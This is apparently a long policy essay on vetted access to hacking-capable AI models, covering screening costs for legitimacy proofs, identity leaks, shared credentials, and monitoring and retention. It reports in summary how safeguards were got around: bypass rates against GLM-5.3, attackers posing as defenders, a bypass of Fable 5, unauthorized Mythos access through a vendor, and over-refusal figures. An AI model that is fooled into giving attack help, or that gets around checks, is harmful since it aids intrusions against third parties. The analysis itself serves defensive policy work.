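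The evaluation company Vals made a comparison closer to the choice an approved user faces. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report by WIRED, GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak access met about 81% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. At those rates, a user would meet more objectives by switching to DeepSeek if GPT-6 Sol refused more than about 10% of requests. In the harder break-in, GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21, which raises that threshold to 22%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. Because the tests involved attacking networks, these thresholds are only a rough guide for people defending them.

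### Does gating disarm only defenders?

Many people took the Hugging Face case as proof that restrictions hurt defenders but not attackers. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, described the same asymmetry, since the attacking agent had no usage restrictions.

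But the attack in this case was an AI developer's own test with the safeguards turned down. Criminals face the same hosted safeguards as everyone else. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, and the Amazon bypass of Fable 5 shows that its safeguards can fail too. Soni and Singh also note that attackers in recent breaches fooled models by posing as defenders. Still, a criminal who can't get past the safeguards has to settle for an open model.

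How much an attacker loses by using GLM-5.3 depends on which closed model he would otherwise have used. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, so an attacker who can't get Mythos loses little. The Straits Times reports that the security firm Irregular found a larger difference with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It completed nine of ten attack scenarios and GLM-5.3 completed three of 13, although the two sets of tests weren't identical. Access to a capable model may still not be enough to make a criminal effective. GuidePoint Security's *China's new open source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a copy of an Axios report from June, quotes the company's consultant Jason Baker. He had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to comply, but he also said that much of the AI-made malware found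 in real attacks wasn't very good.

Defenders can download the same open models, and vetted defenders can also use the hosted ones. Fasano and colleagues credit the members of Project Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. According to a summary reproduced by Mediafax, another paper compared 13 large firms that had access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't admit. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large firms from other countries. Anthropic chose the 13, and they may have been improving faster anyway. Bug bounty hunters who had worked on the 13 firms' code moved on to other companies' software, so some of the benefit may have spread to firms outside the programme.

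A defender who is neither vetted nor prepared is at a real disadvantage to a criminal. She discovers the block during an attack, whereas a criminal has time to choose a model beforehand. She may also lack the hardware to run a model herself. The blogger jyn (2026) estimates in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that running even GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper version, takes $5,000 to $15,000 of equipment. A criminal can rent time on someone else's machine without worrying about exposing a client's secrets.

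Governments could make things worse for blocked users by banning foreign models. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that had refused it. That overlooks American open-weight models such as Llama, but a ban would still have denied Hugging Face GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for this kind of work at the time, and criminals would have ignored it.

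Gates on hosted models might also slow open models. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits, since Fable's classifiers would have kept the most dangerous answers out of the training data. This explanation is plausible but unproven. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos in Anthropic's tests only a month later, so any such effect didn't hold back every Chinese developer for long.

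Z.ai has since withheld the weights of its own open model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and let vetted security partners evaluate it first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary gate with the ongoing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable models. Two weeks is enough to fix some flaws, but it is much shorter than the months-long lag between closed and open models. Z.ai also can't extend the delay once the weights are out. Defenders outside the vetted group got the model on the same day as attackers.

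## What a proof of legitimacy must achieve

Anyone can run an open-weight model without proving they are legitimate, so a vetted access programme competes for legitimate users partly on how little it requires of them. It must also keep out impostors, which is usually harder when it requires less. Forms, fees and waiting are worth imposing only if they deter impostors much more than legitimate users.

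Separating legitimate users from others is what economists call a screening problem. One side can't tell which kind of person it is dealing with, so it sets a condition that one kind will meet and the other won't find worth meeting.

### The screening condition

Let *c* be what the proof costs a legitimate user in money, time and worry, and *v* what access is worth to her. Let *C* and *V* be the same amounts for an impostor. The proof separates them if

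*c* < *v* and *C* > *V*.

Access must be worth the burden of proving legitimacy for a legitimate user, but not worth the burden of faking it for an impostor. Charging a high price alone would fail, because both would pay the same amount and the impostor may value access more. OpenAI doesn't sell approval, and warns customers that a contract or purchase won't guarantee access to Daybreak.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proof costs a legitimate user $300, counting a security key, a subscription and several hours of her time. A consultant who values access at $2,000 would gain $1,700 if approved, so she would apply even with a one-in-six chance of approval. An equally honest volunteer who maintains an open-source library values access at $200, so she doesn't apply.

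If an impostor pays $5,000 (*C*) for a stolen identity and a shell company, and access is worth $50,000 (*V*) to him, the second half of the condition fails by a wide margin. The developer can still deter him if it is likely enough to stop him before he gains anything, either by rejecting his application or by catching him afterwards. If the chance of stopping him is *q*, he gives up when (1 − *q*)*V* < *C*, so *q* must exceed 1 − *C*/*V*, which is 90% in this example.

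*V* is the extra value the impostor gets from the developer's model over his best alternative. If an open-weight model would already earn him $40,000, access is worth only another $10,000, and a 50% chance of being stopped is enough to make him indifferent. The same alternative reduces what access is worth to the consultant. Some impostors won't be deterred at all. An intelligence service, for example, may value access so highly that no realistic cost deters it, in which case the developer has to detect it.

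### Subsidies and later monitoring

The volunteer needs a subsidy of just over $100 to make applying worthwhile. With $150 towards the key and subscription, she comes out $50 ahead. If the impostor collects the $150 too, his cost falls to $4,850 and the required chance of stopping him rises from 90% to 90.3%. A modest subsidy therefore weakens security very little, although it does nothing for a volunteer who is mainly worried about handing over her passport.

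Subsidizing the volunteer's proof may also be good value for everyone else. Access is worth $200 to her, but if thousands of companies use her library, a repair could be worth far more to them than the subsidy costs. The consultant would have applied anyway, so paying her brings in nobody new. Model credits, which both companies offer to some defenders, are less effective at bringing in new applicants because an applicant has to pay for the proof before she knows whether she will get the credits.

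*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access procedures. This could matter for a university laboratory that has built a useful biology model but can't afford to host it, since releasing the weights would otherwise be the cheapest way to share it.

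Monitoring after approval raises *q*. If vetting stops a share *s* of impostors and monitoring stops a share *m* of those who get through, the impostor is deterred when (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*) < *C*/*V*. The table shows how much monitoring the developer needs in this example.

| Impostors stopped by vetting | Share of the rest that monitoring must stop |
|---|---|
| None | More than 90% |
| 50% | More than 80% |
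| 80% | More than 50% |
| More than 90% | None |

Monitoring can therefore replace some of the proof, which helps people who find it expensive, but it can also reduce the value of access. A tester's contracts might forbid her to let a developer keep client data, so she can use the model for only a tenth of her work. Access that would have been worth $2,000 to her is then worth $200, and she has the same reason as the volunteer to stay away.

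Punishment also helps deter impostors. Suppose the impostor would lose another $20,000 if caught, through prosecution or the loss of his business. A 65% chance of being stopped would then deter him. The threat of punishment is the main security argument for knowing who users are, but it works only if the name he gives is his own and a court can reach him.

### What each kind of proof establishes

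| Proof | What it establishes | Legitimate users it misses | How an impostor could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity | A real person stands behind the account | People without accepted documents, or who work under another name | Steal, forge or borrow a document |
| Employer | An organisation employs her | Freelancers, volunteers and people between jobs | Register a shell company or take a job |
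| Professional certificate | She passed a test of skill | Self-taught people and those who can't afford the exam | Pass the exam |
| Published work | She has done relevant work before | Newcomers and people whose work is confidential | Claim someone else's work, or do some real work |
| Vouching by an institution | Someone with a reputation to lose accepts responsibility for her | People without an affiliation | Deceive or bribe the institution |
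| Written authorisation | The owner permits work on a particular system | People whose work has no single owner to ask | Forge it, or claim to own the system |
| Record of good use | She has behaved well under observation | New users, and those whose data the developer doesn't keep | Behave well until it pays not to |

Identity checks are cheap for the developer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) puts the one-time cost of a commercial check at under $2 per user. But these checks don't show why a user wants access, and Wybitul expects them mainly to discourage misuse and help investigators afterwards. *C* may also be low if stolen documents are easy to buy.

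Requiring a certificate of competence is a reasonable defence against amateurs but a poor one against skilled criminals, who can study for the exam and pass it honestly as easily as a legitimate user. The certificate is hard to get for someone who has no skill and wants the model to supply it, which is the person Bruce Schneier worried about.

The most useful proofs are by-products of legitimate work. A researcher who was publicly credited for reporting a flaw last year can show that credit in a few minutes. An impostor without one has to find and report a real flaw first, which takes skill and leaves him one fewer flaw to exploit. Confidential work produces no public credit, so a programme needs to accept several kinds of proof.

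Vouching can help people who have an affiliation but no public record. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) bases its proposal on the checks banks make on customers to prevent money laundering. A research institution would vouch for its scientists and take responsibility for vetting them. A second layer would screen the model's biological outputs against known sequences, and a third would look for behaviour that doesn't fit the scientist's declared research. The proposal needs no new law, but it depends on institutions vetting carefully, and a university has little reason to do so if it loses nothing by vouching for the wrong person. Independent scientists would need another way to prove they are legitimate.

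Written authorisation is the only proof on the list that shows whether the owner of the payment system had agreed to the attack, which the tester's original request left out. A contract is easy to forge, but the owner could confirm the permission by publishing a short code in the company's domain settings, as companies already do to prove to other online services that they control a domain. The code would specify the tester's account, the permitted systems and the dates. Setting it up might take ten minutes, and an impostor would have to gain control of the domain before asking the model for help attacking it.

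Proving control of a domain would not quite prove ownership, since an intruder who had taken it over could authorise himself. A malware sample has no owner an analyst could ask, and a medical device in a laboratory may have no domain. The method would still fit much of ordinary penetration testing, and it would work for a tester with no employer, certificate or publications.

### Widening access with a good record

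A developer could also let people earn wider access. A new user would begin with tasks that would do little damage if she were dishonest, such as confirming known flaws on an isolated copy of a system. After some months of sound work, she could write exploits for systems whose owners had authorised her, and later get the model with the fewest restrictions.

An honest user loses little but time by building the record, because she would have done the work anyway. The impostor has to imitate that work. If six months of convincing security work cost him $1,500 a month, his total cost rises from $5,000 to $14,000, and the chance of stopping him needs to exceed only 72%. If an AI agent can produce the imitation for $100 a month, the threshold goes back up to almost 89%. A record is therefore stronger evidence when it includes results that outsiders confirm, such as a repair a vendor accepted or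 a test a client commissioned.

Treating an absence of flags as proof of legitimacy would be a mistake, because security professionals attract more flags than other people even when their work is legitimate. A developer that gave more access to users with no flags would favour those who seldom do security work. The developer also keeps no prompts from customers with zero data retention, so it can't judge their conduct that way, and they would need outside confirmation.

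Neither large cybersecurity programme publishes a rule for widening access in this way. Anthropic lets an approved organisation on a suitable plan apply for a higher tier, but it must provide the same evidence as a new applicant. Individuals can't move up, however well they behave. OpenAI considers "trust verification" among other factors. These might include past conduct, but OpenAI doesn't list it. In 2026 it required existing individual members to meet its new account-security rules by 1 October or lose access, so even members with a good record had to pay for a security key.

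The closest thing to a reward for past membership is Anthropic's transfer of Glasswing members into its highest tier without a new application for current models. But the company had chosen most of those members in advance and didn't present the transfer as recognition of how they had used the model. Under the published rules, members can lose access through misconduct but can't extend it through good conduct.

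### Matching proofs to kinds of request

Wybitul proposes asking for proof only when a request needs it. With help from experts, the developer divides sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, then chooses a proof for each category. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, anyone can ask about basic knowledge. A user must verify her identity to get protocols for CRISPR gene editing, and hold a biosafety certificate to get answers about viral surface proteins.

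When the model begins to answer, a classifier decides which category the answer belongs to. If the user has the right proof for that category, she gets the answer; otherwise, the system can refuse and name the proof she needs. In a borderline case, the system might let the model write the answer but log the exchange and review it before sending her the answer.

Requiring proof of legitimacy addresses both false refusals and what Wybitul calls under-refusals, where the model answers something it should have withheld. An attacker who can't ask how to help a virus escape the immune system may ask a series of ordinary questions about viral proteins and assemble the answers himself. No single question looks dangerous enough to refuse, so reading each one more carefully doesn't solve the problem. If the whole category requires a certificate, he can't gain access through clever wording.

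Wybitul argues that verification can be a strict improvement for people who now face refusals. The developer asks for proof only where it would otherwise have refused, so a user who dislikes the check can decline it and be no worse off. This holds as long as the developer doesn't start restricting more requests. But a developer with a verification system may feel freer to restrict requests it used to answer, reasoning that legitimate users can always verify. Verification also reduces safety somewhat, because a few impostors whom a refusal would have stopped will pass the check. Wybitul in effect accepts this by asking only that verification deter "the overwhelming majority" of adversaries.

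Preventing under-refusals has a more obvious downside, because people must now prove something to get answers they used to get freely. Wybitul estimates how many people this affects by searching the topics of a million anonymised conversations with Claude for words related to pathogens. The matching topics accounted for 0.85% of requests. For comparison, an existing set of safety classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries. Wybitul therefore considers the burden acceptable even if the developer demanded verification for every request on those topics.

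The estimate is rough. The search included words such as "neuro" and "cell", which match plenty of harmless biology, and the data came only from Claude's free and Pro plans, so they leave out biologists who use the model through an employer's account. As with false refusals, the average also doesn't show who is most affected, since a small share of all requests could be most of what one virologist asks.

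Wybitul acknowledges further limits. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs. Biosafety certificates aren't available everywhere, so developers would need to approve some scientists by hand until they agreed on equivalents with regional authorities. Linking real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. In cybersecurity, a certificate for the category "exploits" would not show whether the tester may use one on a particular payment system.

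The proposal depends on sorting answers correctly, and Wybitul hadn't tested any of the three methods it describes for doing so. Training a separate model for each group of users would be secure but might require dozens of models. A classifier outside the model is practical now, but it is often weaker than the model, which attackers can exploit. The third method would concentrate each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own module within the model, so answering a virology question would switch on the virology module and trigger a check of the user's permission. An attacker who kept the module switched off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge.

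*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a similar method, GRAM, which trains a model on general text and code along with separate sensitive subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and isolates the resulting abilities. A developer could then offer versions with different abilities to different users. The researchers report that GRAM struck a better balance between removing a chosen ability and keeping the rest than filtering the training data or making a finished model unlearn the ability. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program guard, so the method may not work as well on those larger models.

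### Choosing defenders by whom they protect

Wybitul's system checks whether a user is qualified for a kind of answer. Differential access, a strategy that other researchers set out in 2025, is based on which users would do the most good, and it aims to give defenders a lead over attackers. The developer first measures how well its model can hack and decides what it wants defenders to achieve, such as fewer flaws in common open-source software. It then assesses possible users on maturity, meaning how safely and effectively they could use the model, and criticality, meaning how much other people depend on them.

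The more capable the model, the more selective the developer should be. It can promote a weak model to nearly everyone, offer a stronger one in tiers, and restrict the most dangerous to a few organisations. A maker of operating systems gets access early because its software is critical and it can run the model safely. A water company may be just as critical but have nobody who could run the model safely, so the developer instead gives access to the security firms that protect it. Independent researchers can find flaws that affect millions of people, but there are many of them and they are hard to oversee, so they would probably be among the first to lose access if a new model were much more dangerous.

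This adds the benefit to other people, which the screening condition leaves out. It explains why a developer might subsidise the volunteer maintainer and not the consultant, and why two applicants with equally good documents can get different answers. An applicant who expected the gate to test her honesty is likely to find that difference unfair.

The strategy can also increase existing inequalities and raise questions of competition law, since a developer that chooses which security companies get its best model partly decides which of them do well. Publishing the criteria would help, because an excluded firm could at least see which requirement it had failed to meet. Aspen Digital, a technology programme of the Aspen Institute, argues that developers can publish the rules for early access without revealing sensitive technical details, much as companies publish their rules for reporting vulnerabilities.

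For the most dangerous models, the strategy allows developers to share results instead of access. The developer, or a government, would attack a customer's system with the model and give the customer a report. The customer would only have to prove that it owned the system. Anthropic's rules for managed services work similarly on a smaller scale. An approved firm's staff use Claude and review the findings, and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. By early December Anthropic was also accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model. In both cases the developer has fewer people to vet, but the client must let someone else examine its systems and may have to pay for the work.

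### When identity documents leak

A legitimate user who submits a copy of a passport risks having it stolen. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that attackers had broken into a customer-service system run by an outside contractor. Discord said the breach might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, which the contractor had used to review appeals about users' ages.

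An automated check for a vetted access programme can compare a passport with a selfie and delete both within minutes. But a person who reviews an appeal needs to see the document, perhaps days later, so somebody has to keep it until then. Developers should offer appeals, and they therefore need strict rules on who can open these files and when staff must delete them.

According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Anthropic also relies on a contractor, Persona, which runs checks for OpenAI too, but Anthropic remains the data controller, legally responsible for how and why the data are used. A single break-in at Persona might affect applicants to both programmes, depending on how it separates its customers' data. Criminals could also use the stolen records to identify people likely to hold accounts worth taking over.

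The risk of a leak belongs in *c*. If the consultant thinks there is a 1% chance of a leak that would cost her $2,000, it adds $20 to the cost of her proof and she still applies. For a researcher who works under a false name because she investigates violent criminals, the same leak might be as bad as losing $200,000. That adds $2,000, which is more than access is worth to most people in the example. A leak also lowers *C*, because stolen documents help the next impostor pass an identity check. Requiring a selfie makes this harder, but victims can't replace their faces if someone copies those too.

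### Proving one fact without a name

The developer often needs to know only one fact from an applicant's document, such as whether she is over 18 or holds a current testing certificate. Cryptography allows her to prove that fact without revealing the rest of the document.

In a simple version of such a proof, an accreditor records several facts about a tester, including her name, date of birth and certificate expiry date. It combines each fact with a different random number and puts the result through a hash function, which produces a code that nobody can practically reverse. Then it signs the list of codes. To prove that her certificate is current, the tester sends the developer the signed list, the expiry date and the random number that goes with it. The developer recalculates the code for that date, finds it on the list and checks the signature. The developer can't practically work out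 her name or date of birth from the other codes. Some digital driving licences use this principle to prove a person's age.

The signed list looks the same each time, so two companies that compared records could tell they were dealing with the same tester. With more advanced methods, called zero-knowledge proofs, she can convince the developer that she has a valid signature without showing it. Either way, she must also prove that she holds a secret key linked to the certificate, because otherwise she could lend the certificate to a friend.

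Complete anonymity would weaken the security argument for vetting. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access rules to a model's abilities, justifies identity checks for users of more capable models partly by the need for "someone identifiable" to be accountable for how the models are used. If a developer can't recognise a user, she could return after a ban and would be hard to prosecute.

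A pseudonym can solve the first problem. The user's software calculates it from her secret key and the company's name, so she always has the same pseudonym at Anthropic and a different one at OpenAI. A ban then applies to any new account she opens at the same company. To allow prosecution, the accreditor could keep a record linking the pseudonym to her real name and release it only when a court or an agreed panel finds good evidence of an attack. This leaves fewer copies of her passport in circulation, although the accreditor becomes a more attractive target.

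The content of a tester's work may identify her even if her proof of legitimacy does not. If the developer keeps prompts, a client's name in the code or an unusual area of research could be enough. Such a proof would therefore protect her documents better than her anonymity. OpenAI and Anthropic still ask individuals to verify their identity directly, so a tester who would rather show only a certificate cannot.

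### Taking a proof to another company

Testers can already reuse some proof issued by third parties, such as a certificate or public credit for finding a vulnerability, with any developer that accepts it. But one developer's approval doesn't carry over to another. Neither company's published rules give any credit for the other's approval, and developers don't appear to have published any agreement to recognise each other's vetting. A consultant who wants access to three programmes may therefore have to go through three reviews, though she can use the same security key for each.

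Approval doesn't fully carry over even within Anthropic, which treats a customer's Claude account and Claude Console account as separate organisations. Someone approved on the wrong one has to apply again or ask the account team for help, though they can download their old application as a PDF and reuse their answers.

*Know Your Researcher Bio*, a hackathon prototype, shows how several organisations could rely on a single review of a biologist's legitimacy. A human reviewer examines the scientist's evidence once. The system turns the decision into a signed credential that covers a stated range of work, and she keeps it in a digital wallet. Another organisation can then check the signature, whether the credential is still valid, whether she is its rightful holder and whether it covers what she wants to do. That organisation records the check without receiving her file or the reviewer's notes.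 The team demonstrated this with an AI portal for biology, an order for low-risk synthetic DNA and a page that authorises the use of a laboratory machine. The demonstrations don't show whether competing companies would trust one another's reviewers.

Companies have some good reasons not to accept each other's credentials. Their rules differ, and a company may be harmed by accepting a credential that another issued by mistake. Sharing decisions also changes how errors add up. Suppose each of two companies wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate users and wrongly admits 10% of impostors, and that their errors are independent. If approval by either company gives access to both, a legitimate user who applies to both is refused only 0.25% of the time, but an impostor who does the same gets in 19% of the time.

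| Arrangement | Legitimate users refused by both | Impostors admitted by at least one | Impostors admitted by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 0.25% | 19% | 1% |
| One shared check | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Separate checks, but each accepts the other's approvals | 0.25% | 19% | 19% |

Compared with separate checks, one shared check almost halves an impostor's chance of getting into at least one company's model, which matters if he needs only one. But it makes a legitimate user 20 times as likely to be shut out completely. Accepting each other's approvals is best for legitimate users, but it lets an impostor who deceives either company into both. In practice, separate checks make some of the same errors, especially if the same contractor reads the passports. In the invented case of the tester with two names, both companies refused her for the same reason.

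The companies could also tell each other about misuse. If OpenAI caught an impostor and told Anthropic, he would lose both accounts at once, which raises the chance of stopping him before he benefits. But a false accusation would spread just as quickly, and the tester would have to clear her name with a company that was only repeating what another had told it.

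## Monitoring use and limiting outputs after access is granted

When a developer approves a tester, it knows who she is and what she intends on the day she applies. A month later, a thief may be using her account, or her contract with the payment company may have ended while she still has access to the model. Even an honest tester may mistype a network address and cause the model to attack a company that never agreed to a test. An AI agent can also exceed her authorisation without any mistake on her part. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop.

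Vetting can't catch problems that arise after it ends. The developer can monitor what approved users do, which means they give up some confidentiality, or limit the outputs they receive, which somewhat restricts how they work.

### Access that reached the wrong people

The best-known leak of a gated model came through one of Anthropic's suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small unauthorized group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was an Anthropic contractor and that the group had been using the model since that day and still had access. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment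 and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

Stricter vetting of customers wouldn't have prevented this. Organisations still waiting for an invitation had accepted a restriction that a few outsiders got around on the first day. If the reports are right, Anthropic also either failed to spot the group in its monitoring for two weeks or had spotted it but not yet cut off its access.

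Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some recent misuse of AI models involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from enterprise customers. It doesn't say how many cases there were or whether any of the accounts had vetted access. Anthropic cites these thefts as one reason for storing prompts, so honest customers lose some confidentiality partly because criminals stole other customers' logins. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many approved users it has removed for misuse, which makes it hard to judge how common such misuse is.

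### What a history of requests adds

A classifier can check each exchange without storing it, but some misuse is visible only across many exchanges. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes conversations that each look like ordinary research but together suggest that someone is attempting a cyberattack.

A history also makes weak evidence stronger. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is malicious, and that a classifier finds 10% of a malicious user's requests suspicious, compared with 2% of an ordinary user's. A single suspicious request raises the chance that its sender is malicious from 0.1% to only about 0.5%. If 10 of a user's 100 requests look suspicious, and each is independent of the others, the record is more likely to come from a malicious user by a factor of

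(0.10 / 0.02)¹⁰ × (0.90 / 0.98)⁹⁰ ≈ 4,600.

The chance that the user is malicious is then about 82%.

Counting suspicious requests works much less well for approved testers. If 10% of a tester's honest requests look suspicious, the same share as an attacker's, the calculation can't distinguish the two. Someone has to check what the tester was doing and, ideally, whether the system's owner had agreed to it. The calculation requires only a count of suspicious requests, but to understand a tester's work the developer also needs the text of her requests.

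### What the developers keep and who reads it

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies to Mythos-class models, which include Fable. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, and none of its staff can read them. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small set of approved reviewers may open it. Each access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. The text is deleted automatically after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

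Anthropic describes those exceptions as rare. They are probably less rare for penetration testers, whose ordinary work resembles what the systems are designed to detect. Their most sensitive conversations are therefore the most likely to be kept after the 30 days, and the policy doesn't specify how long.

OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, and can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. The company reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has monitored its frontier models in most internal and external settings since the Hugging Face incident. If the experiments on control are a guide, people may resent this monitoring less than a check aimed at them personally, because it also applies to OpenAI's own staff.

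It is less clear how a flag leads to the loss of access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI can use a safety signal to decide whether to act against an account. Neither company publishes a threshold for these decisions, such as the number or seriousness of flags. An approved tester therefore can't tell whether an unusually aggressive but authorised test puts her account at risk.

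### Undisclosed flaws and client data

When a security researcher asks a model to help confirm a flaw that the vendor hasn't repaired, the logs kept by the model's developer will contain a description of the flaw and perhaps a working exploit. If 1,000 researchers each submit two such flaws a month and the developer keeps everything for 30 days, it will hold about 2,000 of them at any time. One break-in could expose them all, which would make the logs an attractive target for the same criminals that the monitoring is meant to catch.

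Retaining client data also creates a contractual problem. Anthropic's customers told it that when they add another company that stores their data, they have to notify all of their own customers and update contracts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data would conflict with privacy rules. Even where retention is legal, a firm that has promised its clients not to share their data must keep that promise, however good its supplier's intentions.

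Refusing a useful model over its retention requirement isn't good evidence of distrust here, though it normally would be. Anthropic says most of the enterprises it worked with understood why retention was valuable, but many still found it difficult to accept. Anthropic has an interest in that account, but it is believable, because a compliance officer can trust Anthropic completely and still be unable to sign the agreement.

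A tester could remove her client's name and other details before sending a request. This protects the client a little, but it also removes context that might have convinced a classifier or reviewer that the work was legitimate.

### Alternatives to keeping the data

One alternative is zero data retention, although Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows exceptions "where needed to comply with law or combat misuse". Members of its Cyber Verification Program can have zero retention if their organisation has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. The exemption applies to internal use, so a testing firm could rely on it when testing its own systems, but it may not cover work for clients, where confidentiality matters most.

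OpenAI customers approved for Daybreak need a separate approval for zero retention. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted security model, with zero retention must also use Private Safety Processing. This system finds patterns of misuse without letting OpenAI staff read the text.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI previewed a zero-retention safety system in August, when Anthropic was requiring 30 days of data retention from businesses that wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under OpenAI's system, the customer keeps the text in storage it controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related exchanges together and, if they find a risk, send the customer a full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. It may restrict the account on that basis, and a customer who disagrees can choose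 to share the relevant text.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets customers store their Claude logs in their own cloud accounts, with their own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer's own staff for review. Customers can choose customer-held storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider charges for storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers also have to provide staff to handle the alerts.

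| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | Who can read flagged text | What the developer can check | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Mythos-class models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The text itself, across many sessions | How long flagged text is kept |
| Zero retention by exemption | Nowhere after the answer, apart from the exceptions | Normally nobody | Each exchange as it happens | How organisations qualify for an exemption |
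| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff | Patterns across sessions, through automated analysis | What happens if the customer ignores a flag |
| Private Safety Processing with zero retention | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff | The category and severity of an alert | How often alerts are wrong |

The two newer systems differ most in how they would deal with a dishonest customer. If a thief has stolen an employee's login, the employer is the best reviewer, because it can ask the employee whether she sent the requests. But if the company itself is misusing the model, Anthropic's system sends the warning to that same company. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic is also alerted, or whether it would step in if a customer did nothing. Anthropic developed the system with banks and other business customers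 it had reason to trust, for which stolen logins are probably a greater danger than misuse by the company itself. The system would be a poor choice for a small firm whose honesty is still in doubt.

OpenAI's system lets it act against a dishonest customer while knowing very little about what the customer did. An alert for serious exploit development describes exactly the work that a Daybreak Red member has permission to do. If OpenAI restricts the member's account, she may have to reveal some of her client's data to regain access. She would still disclose much less than if every prompt were stored, and she can decide what to include.

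Both systems were still new in early December. According to a Russian-language news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, and Anthropic had opened a beta of its own system to enterprise customers by late November. Until that system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which suggests it could accept less monitoring of companies it already knew well.

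Independent researchers get little from any of this. Zero retention has never applied to individual ChatGPT plans, and Private Safety Processing doesn't cover them either. Anthropic already keeps prompts from its Free, Pro and Max plans. A bug bounty hunter who has passed an identity check on one of these plans may know of several unfixed flaws, but she can't keep them out of the developer's records. Large companies had a say in the rule, which changed within months. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers about its new system, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

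### Can a customer check the machinery?

Automated systems can't analyse encrypted text in the ordinary way, so they have to decrypt it first. Even a customer who holds the keys must trust the software to send out only the permitted signal and not keep a copy of the decrypted text.

Remote attestation can reduce the need for that trust. A special processor computes a code from the software it has loaded and signs the code with a key built into the hardware. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the code with the one for a version that somebody has inspected. It sends the data only if the codes match. The customer then knows which software is running, but attestation can't show that the software is free of mistakes. Any update also changes the code, so somebody has to inspect the new version.

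OpenAI is testing this approach in Private Inference, a related product that isolates prompts and answers while the model processes them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that, according to OpenAI, outsiders can verify the hardware's security. Only a small group of customers had access in late November, and OpenAI hadn't announced a date for a wider launch. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such methods, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including software updates, incidents and appeals. Appeals are difficult because a reviewer who can't see the text can't easily tell whether an alert was mistaken.

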